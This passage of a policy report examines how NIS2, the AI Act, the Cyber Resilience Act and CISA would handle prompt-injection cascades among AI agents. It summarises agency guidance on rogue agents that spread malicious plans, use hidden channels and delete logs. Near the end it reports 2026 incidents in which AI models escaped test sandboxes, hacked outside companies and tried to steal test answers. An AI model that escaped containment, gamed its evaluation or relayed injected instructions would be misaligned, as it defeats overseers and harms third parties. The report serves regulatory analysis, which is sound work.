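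National teams also work together in the CSIRTs network under Article 15. They exchange information about incidents and threats. A member that may be affected by an incident can ask the others to discuss it, and members can also ask the network to discuss a coordinated response and, where possible, carry it out. The network is probably the best place in the EU to recognise an agent cascade, because it brings together the specialists who read the technical details. However, Article 15 does not require it to compare all incoming reports for a common cause.

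Article 16 establishes EU-CyCLONe, a network of national authorities that manage cyber crises, for the largest incidents. It builds a shared picture of the situation, assesses the consequences and proposes countermeasures. Recital 71 describes it as an intermediary between technical experts and politicians. The Commission is a full member when an incident is likely to have a significant effect on sectors that NIS2 covers, and otherwise takes part as an observer. Articles 9 and 16 do not specify who decides that an incident has become large-scale.

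ENISA runs the secretariats of both networks, but the routine reports it receives lack detail. Under Article 23(9), member states send it summaries of anonymised, combined data every three months. ENISA can use these to identify trends but not to trace the path of an attack. During a live incident, it depends on what national authorities choose to pass on.

The system is weakest at the first step, when a company decides whether to report. Suppose an attack costs each of 50 companies €5,000 and none of them realises that it is spreading. Each can reasonably conclude that its incident is not significant, so the CSIRT may receive no reports. If one company recognises the spread, it should report under the test of possible damage to others, and the remaining levels can then start to work. The system therefore depends heavily on someone discovering early how the attack spreads.

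### Orders to companies

National authorities, not the two European networks, have the power to give orders to a company, and that power is strongest for essential entities. Under Article 32(4)(b), an authority can issue binding instructions on the measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident and set a time limit for carrying them out. These could include orders to disconnect an agent or stop using a tool. The authority must normally share its preliminary findings and let the company comment, but under Article 32(8) it need not wait if this would delay an immediate response.

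For important entities, the matching power in Article 33(4)(b) refers to correcting deficiencies and breaches of the law, but leaves out the words about preventing or remedying an incident. An authority could therefore find it harder to order an important entity that has done nothing wrong to disconnect agents. The Directive sets only minimum powers, so national laws can go further.

An authority can order a company in either group to warn customers who may be at risk from a significant threat. It can also fine companies that neglect their security or reporting duties. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. Fines may encourage companies to prepare, but they come too late to contain an outbreak.

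Urgent orders are more complicated across borders. If a Spanish authority traced an attack to an agent service based in the Netherlands, it would generally have to ask its Dutch counterpart to act. Article 37 obliges the Dutch authority to help unless it lacks the competence, the request is disproportionate or national security is at stake, but the article sets no deadline. If the source were a software maker outside NIS2's scope, neither authority could use its NIS2 powers against it.

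### National laws and readiness in late 2026

Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024, but two years later some had still not done so. *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France !* (Boero, 2026) reported in October that the French parliament had again postponed its debate because of a dispute over encryption. The National Assembly has since begun examining the bill, according to *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l’Assemblée* (Marchive, 2026).

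Ireland was also late. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported in August that the country had still not complied. The delay could affect the whole EU because many American technology companies run their European business from Ireland. If such a company makes its European security decisions there, Article 26 puts it under Irish supervision, even if most of its customers are elsewhere.

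Readiness also varies by sector. In *NIS360 2024*, published in March 2025, ENISA compared how mature each sector's cybersecurity was with how critical the sector is. Electricity, telecoms and banking did best. ICT service management, health, public administration, space, maritime transport and gas needed to improve the most. The weakness of ICT service management is a particular concern for agent networks because companies that run agents for business clients would belong to that sector. ENISA rated whole sectors, so the results do not show how well any of them protects its agents.

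### One reporting point or many

A company hit by a single attack may have to report it under several EU laws. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, would simplify this. The original proposal would have companies send their reports through one entry point run by ENISA. According to Conventus Law, this would cover reports under NIS2, DORA and the EU's data protection law, among others. A report under the Cyber Resilience Act could also count as a NIS2 report if it had the necessary information.

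In June 2026 the member states discussed a different design in the Council of the EU, a compromise text whose new Article 23b would create a national entry point. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. According to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), it includes a new approach to reporting cyber and data incidents. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament.

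The outcome could affect how quickly authorities recognise a cascade. If the attack moved from a bank to a cloud company and then to a hospital, a common entry point would receive all three reports, but this would help only if some authority were allowed to compare them. With separate national entry points, authorities would still have to connect cases across borders through the existing networks.

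### The proposal of January 2026

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as COM(2026) 13, would amend NIS2, mainly to make the rules simpler and more uniform. The proposal responds to complaints from member states and others about administrative complexity and overlapping laws, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026).

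The most helpful change for agent cascades is a new Article 37a, which would require ENISA to analyse cross-border cyber risks every year, covering essential and important entities that operate in more than one member state. The analysis could consider which companies depend on a few suppliers and which are such suppliers themselves. ENISA could then recommend that several countries jointly examine a risky company. It would also keep a register of all essential and important entities, whereas the present one covers mainly digital businesses. These changes would give the EU a better view of common exposures but would not show which companies' agents exchange messages.

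Another change could weaken the response. The proposal creates a category of "small mid-caps", companies that are larger than medium-sized companies but have fewer than 750 staff and limited revenue or assets. Those in the Annex I sectors would generally become important entities instead of essential ones. Authorities have no explicit power to order important entities to take measures against an incident, and a cloud company with 400 staff that hosts agents for thousands of businesses could move into this group.

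The Commission would also publish guidelines on what companies may ask of their suppliers, who complain about long and repetitive questionnaires. Standard questions could make the answers easier to compare. But if the guidelines left out questions about models, tools and connections to other agents, companies might stop asking them.

Where the Commission sets detailed security requirements for a type of company, member states could no longer add their own. This would spare an agent provider 27 different sets of rules. But after an attack, a country could not introduce stricter requirements for agents unless the Commission updated the common rules.

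The proposed NIS2 amendments are unlikely to apply before 2028. Markéta Gregorová leads the Parliament's work on the wider cybersecurity package, according to the Council of the EU, and a roadmap signed in April 2026 lists the package among its priorities. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable for the package's main part, the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, with a committee vote in January 2027 and a vote of the full Parliament in March. Once the NIS2 amendments enter into force, member states would have 12 months to write them into national law.

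### AI in the texts

Neither the articles of NIS2 nor the main text of the Commission's 2026 proposal mentions AI agents. Recitals 51 and 89 of NIS2 mention AI as a technology that can help defenders, while the proposal mentions it as one that helps state-backed attackers. Both treat AI as a tool that people use, much as the ESRB's warning does, and not as a system that an attacker might take over.

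This omission matters less because NIS2's duties apply to computer systems in general. The Commission could also make some of these duties more specific without changing the Directive. Article 23(11) allows it to specify what information an incident report must contain, so it could require companies to state whether an agent was involved and which other organisations' agents it had contacted. Under Article 21(5), it could set technical requirements for agents used by the types of company listed there.

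It could not use these powers to bring in software makers or other businesses that the annexes leave out. That would take an amendment. Under Article 40, the Commission must review NIS2 by 17 October 2027, including its sectors and size thresholds, and propose changes to the law if necessary.

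## CISA: critical infrastructure and national functions

In the United States, CISA usually has to persuade companies to act against an attack, while a national authority in the EU can order a hospital or a cloud company to do so. But CISA has put more work than the EU's NIS2 authorities into tracing how a failure in one sector harms another.

### Critical infrastructure and CISA's duties

Section 5195c(e) of title 42 of the U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on its security, economy, public health or safety.

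The definition sets no minimum company size, so it could cover a small company that hosts purchasing agents and might escape NIS2, provided enough depended on it. Software and online services can qualify because the definition includes virtual systems. But the harm has to be national, and an attack that costs 50 companies a few thousand dollars each would be far too small. The words "incapacity or destruction" fit a crashed computer better than a hijacked agent, which may keep working while it changes bank details. A lawyer could argue that a payment system nobody can trust is incapacitated, but it is unclear from the text whether that counts.

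The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead federal body called a Sector Risk Management Agency. The Environmental Protection Agency leads on water, for example, and the Treasury on finance. CISA leads eight sectors, including information technology and communications, so it would probably be the first point of contact for AI developers and companies that host agents. AI has no sector of its own, but the president could create one without a new law because the Code provides for reviews of the list of sectors.

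Section 652 of title 6 of the U.S. Code sets out the duties of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency must "coordinate a national effort" to protect critical infrastructure and help owners and operators "upon request". The Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, must draw up a national protection plan with the sector agencies, recommend protective measures and share threat analysis. The section does not authorize CISA to give orders to private companies.

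The words "upon request" appear again in section 655 of the U.S. Code, which covers help for private owners of critical infrastructure. A company has to suspect a problem before it asks for help, and the owner of an infected agent may not notice the infection. CISA can still issue a public warning, but someone has to tell it about the attack first.

### From lists of assets to functions

Federal protection of infrastructure once focused on individual assets, such as dams and power stations. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the limits of this approach led officials to focus on functions instead. They now also study how systems depend on one another and try to make any single component less critical. Federal programmes still combine the two approaches.

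In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, including supplying water, distributing electricity and providing medical care. A function belongs on the list if its disruption, corruption or dysfunction would have a debilitating effect on the country. The word "corruption" fits agent cascades better than the statutory definition does, because a function can be corrupted while every computer involved is still running.

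A hypothetical attack shows how a map of these functions works. Suppose an attacker hijacks the dispatch agents that a software company runs for several hundred freight firms. The agents send lorries carrying chlorine to the wrong places and record every delivery as complete. A list of sectors would put the software company under information technology, the lorries under transport, the chlorine under chemicals, waterworks under water and hospitals under healthcare, so several lead agencies would each see part of the problem.

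An analyst with a function map starts with the failed function, in this case transporting cargo by road, and asks which other functions depend on it. Supplying water requires chlorine, and medical care requires treated water, for dialysis among other things. At each step, the analyst checks how long the next function can continue without its supply and whether it has a substitute. Five days of misdirected deliveries do little harm if every waterworks holds ten days of chlorine, but if a fifth of them hold only three days' supply, those plants run out before deliveries resume. The map shows which hospitals those plants serve, and CISA could tell the plants to check their tanks before anyone reported a shortage.

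A map of how functions depend on each other can trace the damage from an attack, but it doesn't show how the attack spreads between agents. A freight company's dispatch agents might pass an attacker's instructions to a bank's invoice agent, even though the bank hardly depends on the freight company. To trace that spread, CISA would need a second map showing which agents exchange messages. CISA could more easily record common exposures, such as which functions rely on the same AI model.

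In National Security Memorandum 22, issued in April 2024, President Biden directed CISA to compile a non-public list of systemically important entities, which are organisations whose failure could cause nationally significant harm that cascades to others. Hubs in a network of AI agents pose a similar risk. An earlier list, made under a 2013 executive order, excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services, so it would have left out much of the software that agents run on. The government uses the 2024 list to help decide whom to assist first, but being on it does not by itself oblige a company to do anything.

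The memorandum's force in late 2026 is unclear. It directs federal agencies, not companies, and a president can replace it without Congress. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of it and other infrastructure policies. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in May 2026 that the government was moving from broadly designating entities to a function-based approach with measurable resilience targets, according to ExecutiveGov. The list of important entities may therefore matter less, even if the memorandum still stands. CISA would keep its duties under section 652 even if the memorandum were replaced. When Biden signed it, SecurityWeek reported that CISA had already been working towards its goals.

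Andersen's approach includes CI Fortify, a programme that helps organisations keep essential operations going during a cyber incident and recover quickly. This could be valuable in an agent cascade because, for example, a waterworks that can order chlorine by telephone can switch off its purchasing agent and keep operating.

### Orders and advice

CISA's power to compel depends on who is on the receiving end.

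| Power | Who must comply | Possible use in an agent cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and emergency directives | Federal civilian agencies | Disconnect an agent or remove a tool across the government |
| Subpoena to identify the owner of a vulnerable system | Companies that hold the owner's details, such as internet providers | Warn the owner of an exposed system linked to critical infrastructure |
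| Mandatory incident reports, once the rule is in force | Certain companies in the 16 sectors | Learn that an attack has happened |
| Alerts, guidance and technical help | Nobody | Describe the attack and recommend a response |

The directives are the strongest of these powers. Executive Order 14409, a 2026 order on AI, directed CISA to use them to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. Days later CISA set deadlines as short as three days for repairing the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). An emergency directive can also cover systems that contractors run for an agency. If CISA told every civilian agency to disconnect a compromised agent service, the vendor would have a strong commercial reason to fix the service for all its customers.

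CISA can use its subpoena power to find out whom to warn, but not to tell the owner what to do. The power covers only systems with a specific security vulnerability. An agent open to prompt injection might not qualify, since almost every agent is open to it to some degree.

CISA once regulated high-risk chemical plants under a programme that Congress let expire in July 2023, though section 652 still mentions it. Other regulators can give orders in some sectors. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding security rules for pipelines. But these powers vary widely. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its attempt to require cyber security checks of water systems after several states challenged it in court. In the chlorine example, CISA could give each lead agency the same technical advice and still see five different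 responses.

### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will extend that duty to private companies once CISA's final rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the law as a response to concerns about the government's reliance on voluntary reports, concerns that grew after the Colonial Pipeline attack and the SolarWinds supply-chain attack.

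Covered companies will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The first American incident report is therefore due at the same time as the second NIS2 report. As under NIS2, an unnoticed infection does not trigger the deadline.

The proposed rule of April 2024 would cover a company in any of the 16 sectors if it exceeds the government's size limit for small businesses or meets criteria for its sector. One criterion would cover makers of software with privileged access to computing resources. A program that lets an AI agent run commands on its owner's computer could plausibly qualify, so CIRCIA might apply to makers of self-hosted agent software, whom NIS2 leaves out. It is less certain how the rule would treat a free program maintained by volunteers.

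A company would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems, a serious effect on safety, or a disruption of its business. It would also have to report unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider or supply chain, even if the damage was small. This last requirement could cover an infection from a hosted agent service, but it applies less clearly to one from a customer's agent, because a customer is not normally part of a company's supply chain.

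The act handles linked events better than NIS2 does. Its definition of a significant cyber incident includes "a group of related cyber incidents" that together are likely to harm the economy, national security or public health. CISA must review such incidents and publicise ways to prevent similar attacks. If the same injected text hit 50 companies, CISA could treat the infections as one event. It would still need reports from enough of the 50 to notice the pattern, and each company's loss may be too small to meet the reporting threshold.

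If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the case to the Justice Department. CISA cannot impose a fine itself. The act also limits regulators' use of a report to penalise the company that sent it, which may encourage companies to be frank about how an agent was hijacked.

*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 legal deadline for the incident reporting rule and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review in late November. Many of the comments on the 2024 proposal had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork, and Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the White House review gives companies a last chance to make their case. The final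 rule could drop the parts of the proposal that would be most useful against agent cascades.

CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports on 9 November. It hopes better data will help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. Making that connection is the main difficulty with a cascade. According to Mascellino, the form has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. A hijacked agent doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. One victim might call a prompt injection social engineering because the attacker used persuasive text, while another might choose insider threat because a trusted agent did the damage. A question about AI agents and a space for the injected text would make such reports easier to match.

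### Staff and budget

CISA has less capacity for this work than it had two years ago. MeriTalk reported in June 2026 that the agency's latest headcount was 2,389, down from about 3,300 in January 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's leadership admitted in a November 2025 staff memo that about 40% of positions in key mission areas were vacant.

The administration has sent mixed signals about CISA's future. Its fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut the agency's funding by as much as $707 million and its staff by up to 766 full-time employees, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). MeriTalk put the proposed cut at nearly 900 positions. Yet Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the department planned to rebuild CISA's workforce over about a year after the Senate confirmed a new director. In September,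 the agency still had an acting director and was about to add roughly 250 people, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). If all of them started and nobody else left, CISA would return to about 80% of its January 2025 size.

The staff shortage matters more for an agency that relies on advice than for one that relies on orders. Staff have to read the reports, recognise when two describe the same attack and call the companies that might be next. New employees also need time to build personal contacts before companies will share embarrassing information with them.

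### The law on sharing threat information

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains that Congress authorised companies to share information about threats with the government and each other. The Act also gives them some protection against lawsuits over the sharing, antitrust claims and public disclosure. Without this protection, two rival suppliers might hesitate to compare the messages their agents had received from a shared customer.

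The act has lapsed twice, for six weeks in late 2025 and for a few days in early 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would do so. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long-term renewal only if it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

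It is hard to tell how much the lapses have mattered. Companies may keep sharing without the protections, and Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing threat information, told Roll Call that not much had changed. But established members of such groups may be the least likely to stop. A company that has never shared anything, such as a small agent provider whose service has just infected its customers, is more likely to ask a lawyer before sharing.

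The act also predates the technology. Experts worry that this makes AI-specific threats difficult to report, according to Bureaucracy Times's account of a 20 November report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The information the act protects includes methods of causing a legitimate "user" of a system to unwittingly defeat its security. This describes prompt injection almost perfectly if an AI agent counts as a user, but the act does not say whether it does. Companies must also remove personal information unrelated to the threat before they share anything. If an injection is hidden in a patient's referral letter, this could take time that defenders do not have.

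### Five groups of risk from AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance for companies that it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The guidance sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Risk group | Main concern | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker inherits a procurement agent's access and approves payments |
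| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only once, or poorly separates its agents | An attacker takes over a scheduling tool in a customer support system and moves on to the billing and refund agents |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal harmfully or obeys the wrong person | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
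| Structural | Links between agents and tools spread faults and attacks | A small planning fault ends in a compromised agent and exposed data |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted | Several agents together produce a wrong payment, and the scattered logs hide which one caused it |

A security cascade would involve most of these groups at once. Structural links determine where it can spread, privileges determine what it can do once there, and poor accountability slows efforts to trace it. A company that assigned each group to a different team might overlook how they combine.

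The structural scenario contains the guidance's fullest account of a cascade. A fault makes a set of agents repeatedly plan the same work and hand each other vague tasks, until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents then start inventing results, which others accept as true. While the system is in this state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent, which exploits the others' trust to spread false information and reach sensitive data.

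This chain begins as an accident and becomes an attack only when an agent picks the bad tool. Investigators would have difficulty deciding when it became a security incident. In such a cascade, an attacker could also benefit from waiting, because agents in a strained system make worse choices about which tools to trust.

In a separate passage on "rogue agents", the guidance describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious plans directly to others, exploit the way agents reach agreement, and communicate through hidden channels. It warns that this could cause large-scale misbehaviour that is hard to attribute or contain. Researchers have demonstrated similar self-propagating attacks. The guidance does not estimate how likely any of this is, and all its scenarios take place inside one organisation.

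### How well the advice would contain a cascade

Several recommendations would lower the reproduction number. The guidance recommends that organisations give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of trusted agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. It also recommends separating high-risk agents from the rest and keeping a single log of all exchanges between agents. Separation reduces contacts between agents, and the log would show which agents infected which others, at least within the organisation.

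Identity checks would help less, because a hijacked agent stays registered and can still sign its messages. The guidance suggests lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves oddly, which would help only if the infection changed its behaviour in a way a monitor could detect.

The advice to have agents check one another has a similar weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. If all the approving agents run on the same model, one injected text may fool them all. The guidance lists attacks on agents' consensus among the risks, but it does not tell organisations to use different models for this purpose.

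The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would limit direct damage, but it may not stop an infection from spreading. In Zha and Wang's tests, an agent with few permissions passed the attacker's instructions to one that had more. A low-risk scheduling agent could pass instructions to another company's payment agent in the same way. Many organisations also already use agents for riskier work than the advice allows, since the agencies themselves say that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence.

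### AI security within cyber security

The agencies advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline, because agents use ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. Established methods such as limiting access, layering defences and preparing for incidents therefore apply to them. Separate teams for AI and cyber security could also miss attacks that pass between AI and other systems.

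This is persuasive as advice to a company, and the experiments support part of it. The sandbox that stopped every attack in the tests by Zhang and colleagues is an old security technique. But the agencies also identify gaps in existing practice. They say that current threat catalogues focus on weaknesses in language models, while industry reports focus on misuse of AI platforms, so some attacks specific to agents may go unrecorded. They also say that examining each component separately is not enough, because many risks come from how components interact. They recommend safety engineering methods that analyse the whole system, including the people in it.

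These agencies use "the whole system" to mean one organisation's agents, tools and staff. A later section considers whether the same reasoning should apply to legal mandates. A hospital can quickly move its AI security under its existing security team, but this doesn't give any authority the power to examine the hospital's agents and its suppliers' agents together.

The guidance is also voluntary. CISA (2026) announced it as "actionable recommendations to help organizations" deal with the risks, and it carries a disclaimer that it offers general information, not legal advice. It could gain force indirectly, for example if a regulator, insurer or large customer required it. CISA could also issue a directive making parts of it compulsory for federal civilian agencies.

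Each organisation adopts the guidance on its own. It should test how it would detect, contain and recover from an agent compromise, and share useful intelligence with trusted partners. But the guidance sets no deadline for warning a company whose agent has just received an infected message, and it makes nobody responsible for telling many companies when they can safely reconnect. Two firms could follow every recommendation and still restart their agents at different times, and the firm that cleaned up first could catch the infection again from the other.

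## What AI law and product-security law add

NIS2 and CISA deal mainly with organisations that run important services. Two newer EU laws deal with the technology those organisations use. The AI Act covers AI models and the systems that companies build on them, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. Together they cover developers that only publish a model and makers of agent software that customers run themselves, both of which NIS2 mostly leaves out.

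### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is separate from the one that governs the ESRB. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

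The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw in a model passes down this chain to every agent that runs on it, so the definition describes a common exposure well. It fits less well when a hijacked agent infects another customer's agent, which may run on a different company's model, although a lawyer could stretch the phrase to cover that case.

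The link to high-impact capabilities is a bigger obstacle. Agents' vulnerability to prompt injection doesn't come from their models being too capable, and in the experiments described earlier, stronger models were often harder to infect. A cascade among cheap, older models could do serious damage without involving a systemic risk in this sense.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* supports a broader reading. Its examples of systemic risk include the effects of interaction and tool use, models that copy themselves, and an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city or field of activity. A recital cannot override the definition, but a large cascade among agents on a leading model would probably qualify.

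### Duties of model developers

The strictest rules for models apply only to those with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether it is designated, so heavy use in agents could bring a smaller model under the rules.

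*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack. This last duty covers theft and tampering, so a developer whose model readily follows injected instructions would more likely fail the testing and risk-reduction duties than this one.

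Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The "irreversible" requirement is hard to meet, since even Heritage Valley recovered its hospital systems after about a week. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers who sign it are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

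These reports may not reach the people best placed to recognise a cascade. Article 55 requires developers to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines those authorities as the bodies that supervise compliance with it, not the incident response teams that receive NIS2 reports. A developer also has to learn of an incident before it can report it, which is difficult if customers run downloaded copies of the model on their own computers.

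### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. PPC Land reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

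Companies that build agents on someone else's model can use a dedicated channel to report suspected violations by the model's developer, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An agent vendor that found a dangerous weakness in a model could therefore alert the AI Office even if the developer ignored its complaints.

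Interim measures are the power best suited to an outbreak. In urgent cases, they let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. But the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act, and a developer may have followed every rule while its customers' agents infected one another. Withdrawing a hosted model would also stop every uninfected agent that relied on it, and withdrawing a published model would not stop the copies that users had already downloaded.

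### Agents as AI systems

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the Act's rules for models and AI systems sufficient to cover agents, but calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated things, the model and the system, and often two companies with different duties.

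Under the EU AI Act, the agent's provider has extensive security and risk-management duties only if the agent is a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. It later proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months because the supporting standards were late, and those rules were not among the ones it began to enforce in August.

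An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only purposes such as automation, convenience or efficiency. An agent that orders chlorine for a waterworks would probably be excluded.

For high-risk systems, the Act comes close to dealing with links between agents. Their providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include use resulting from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". A provider could hardly ignore the possibility that another company's agent would send its product malicious instructions. But the duty applies to each product separately, and nobody has to examine the network the products form together.

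### Agent software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to "products with digital elements", which are software and hardware products that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. The basic duties are the same for companies of any size, including a five-person company that sells an agent program.

| Agent software | Likely position |
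|---|---|
| Paid agent program that customers install | Covered |
| The vendor's server, if the installed program needs it to work | Covered as part of the product |
| Agent that customers use only through a website | Usually a service, so a matter for NIS2 |
| Commercial add-on sold separately | Covered |
| Free open-source agent that nobody earns money from | Not covered |
| Downloadable model weights | Unclear, because the Act defines software as computer code |

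OpenClaw shows the limits of this coverage. A company that sold a version of it would be responsible for that version's security, but volunteers who gave the program away would not. Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act also becomes relevant when a coding agent's output goes into a product with digital elements.

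Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and ENISA at the same time, so ENISA sees individual cases, which it does not routinely do under NIS2.

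The Act's recitals give the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. M.E.Doc's maker would have had to report such an attack, tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what they could do about it. If an agent program or add-on were compromised, that message could reach thousands of owners directly, but not the companies whose agents had since been infected by those owners' agents.

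The Act is harder to apply to prompt injection. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" is a good description of an agent's tendency to obey injected text. Read literally, the definition could require a manufacturer to file a report whenever it had reliable evidence that an attacker had injected instructions into its agents, and the authorities might receive more reports than they could use. A manufacturer might also argue that the weakness lies in a model it bought from someone else. The Commission could settle much of this with guidance.

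### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment. The Next Web reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to steal the hidden answers to their test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

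None of these cases was a security cascade. The agents broke into outside computer systems on their own initiative, not because an attacker had hijacked them, and the disclosures do not describe them infecting other organisations' agents. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through their unsanctioned message board, but all belonged to one company. The cases are still a useful test because regulators had to work out which rules apply when an agent harms an organisation that never agreed to deal with it.

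OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

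In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that these could open that month or be delayed until January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission said publicly only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Five months after the first disclosure, it had not opened formal proceedings.

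### The dispute over the research exemption

The planned investigations may fail on a point of law. According to the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that both incidents happened during tests and are therefore exempt.

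Under the same article, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data. This exclusion seems to favour the Commission, since the agents attacked real companies. But the companies that ran the test could answer that they had planned a simulation and that an accidental escape does not turn it into a real-world trial.

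Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

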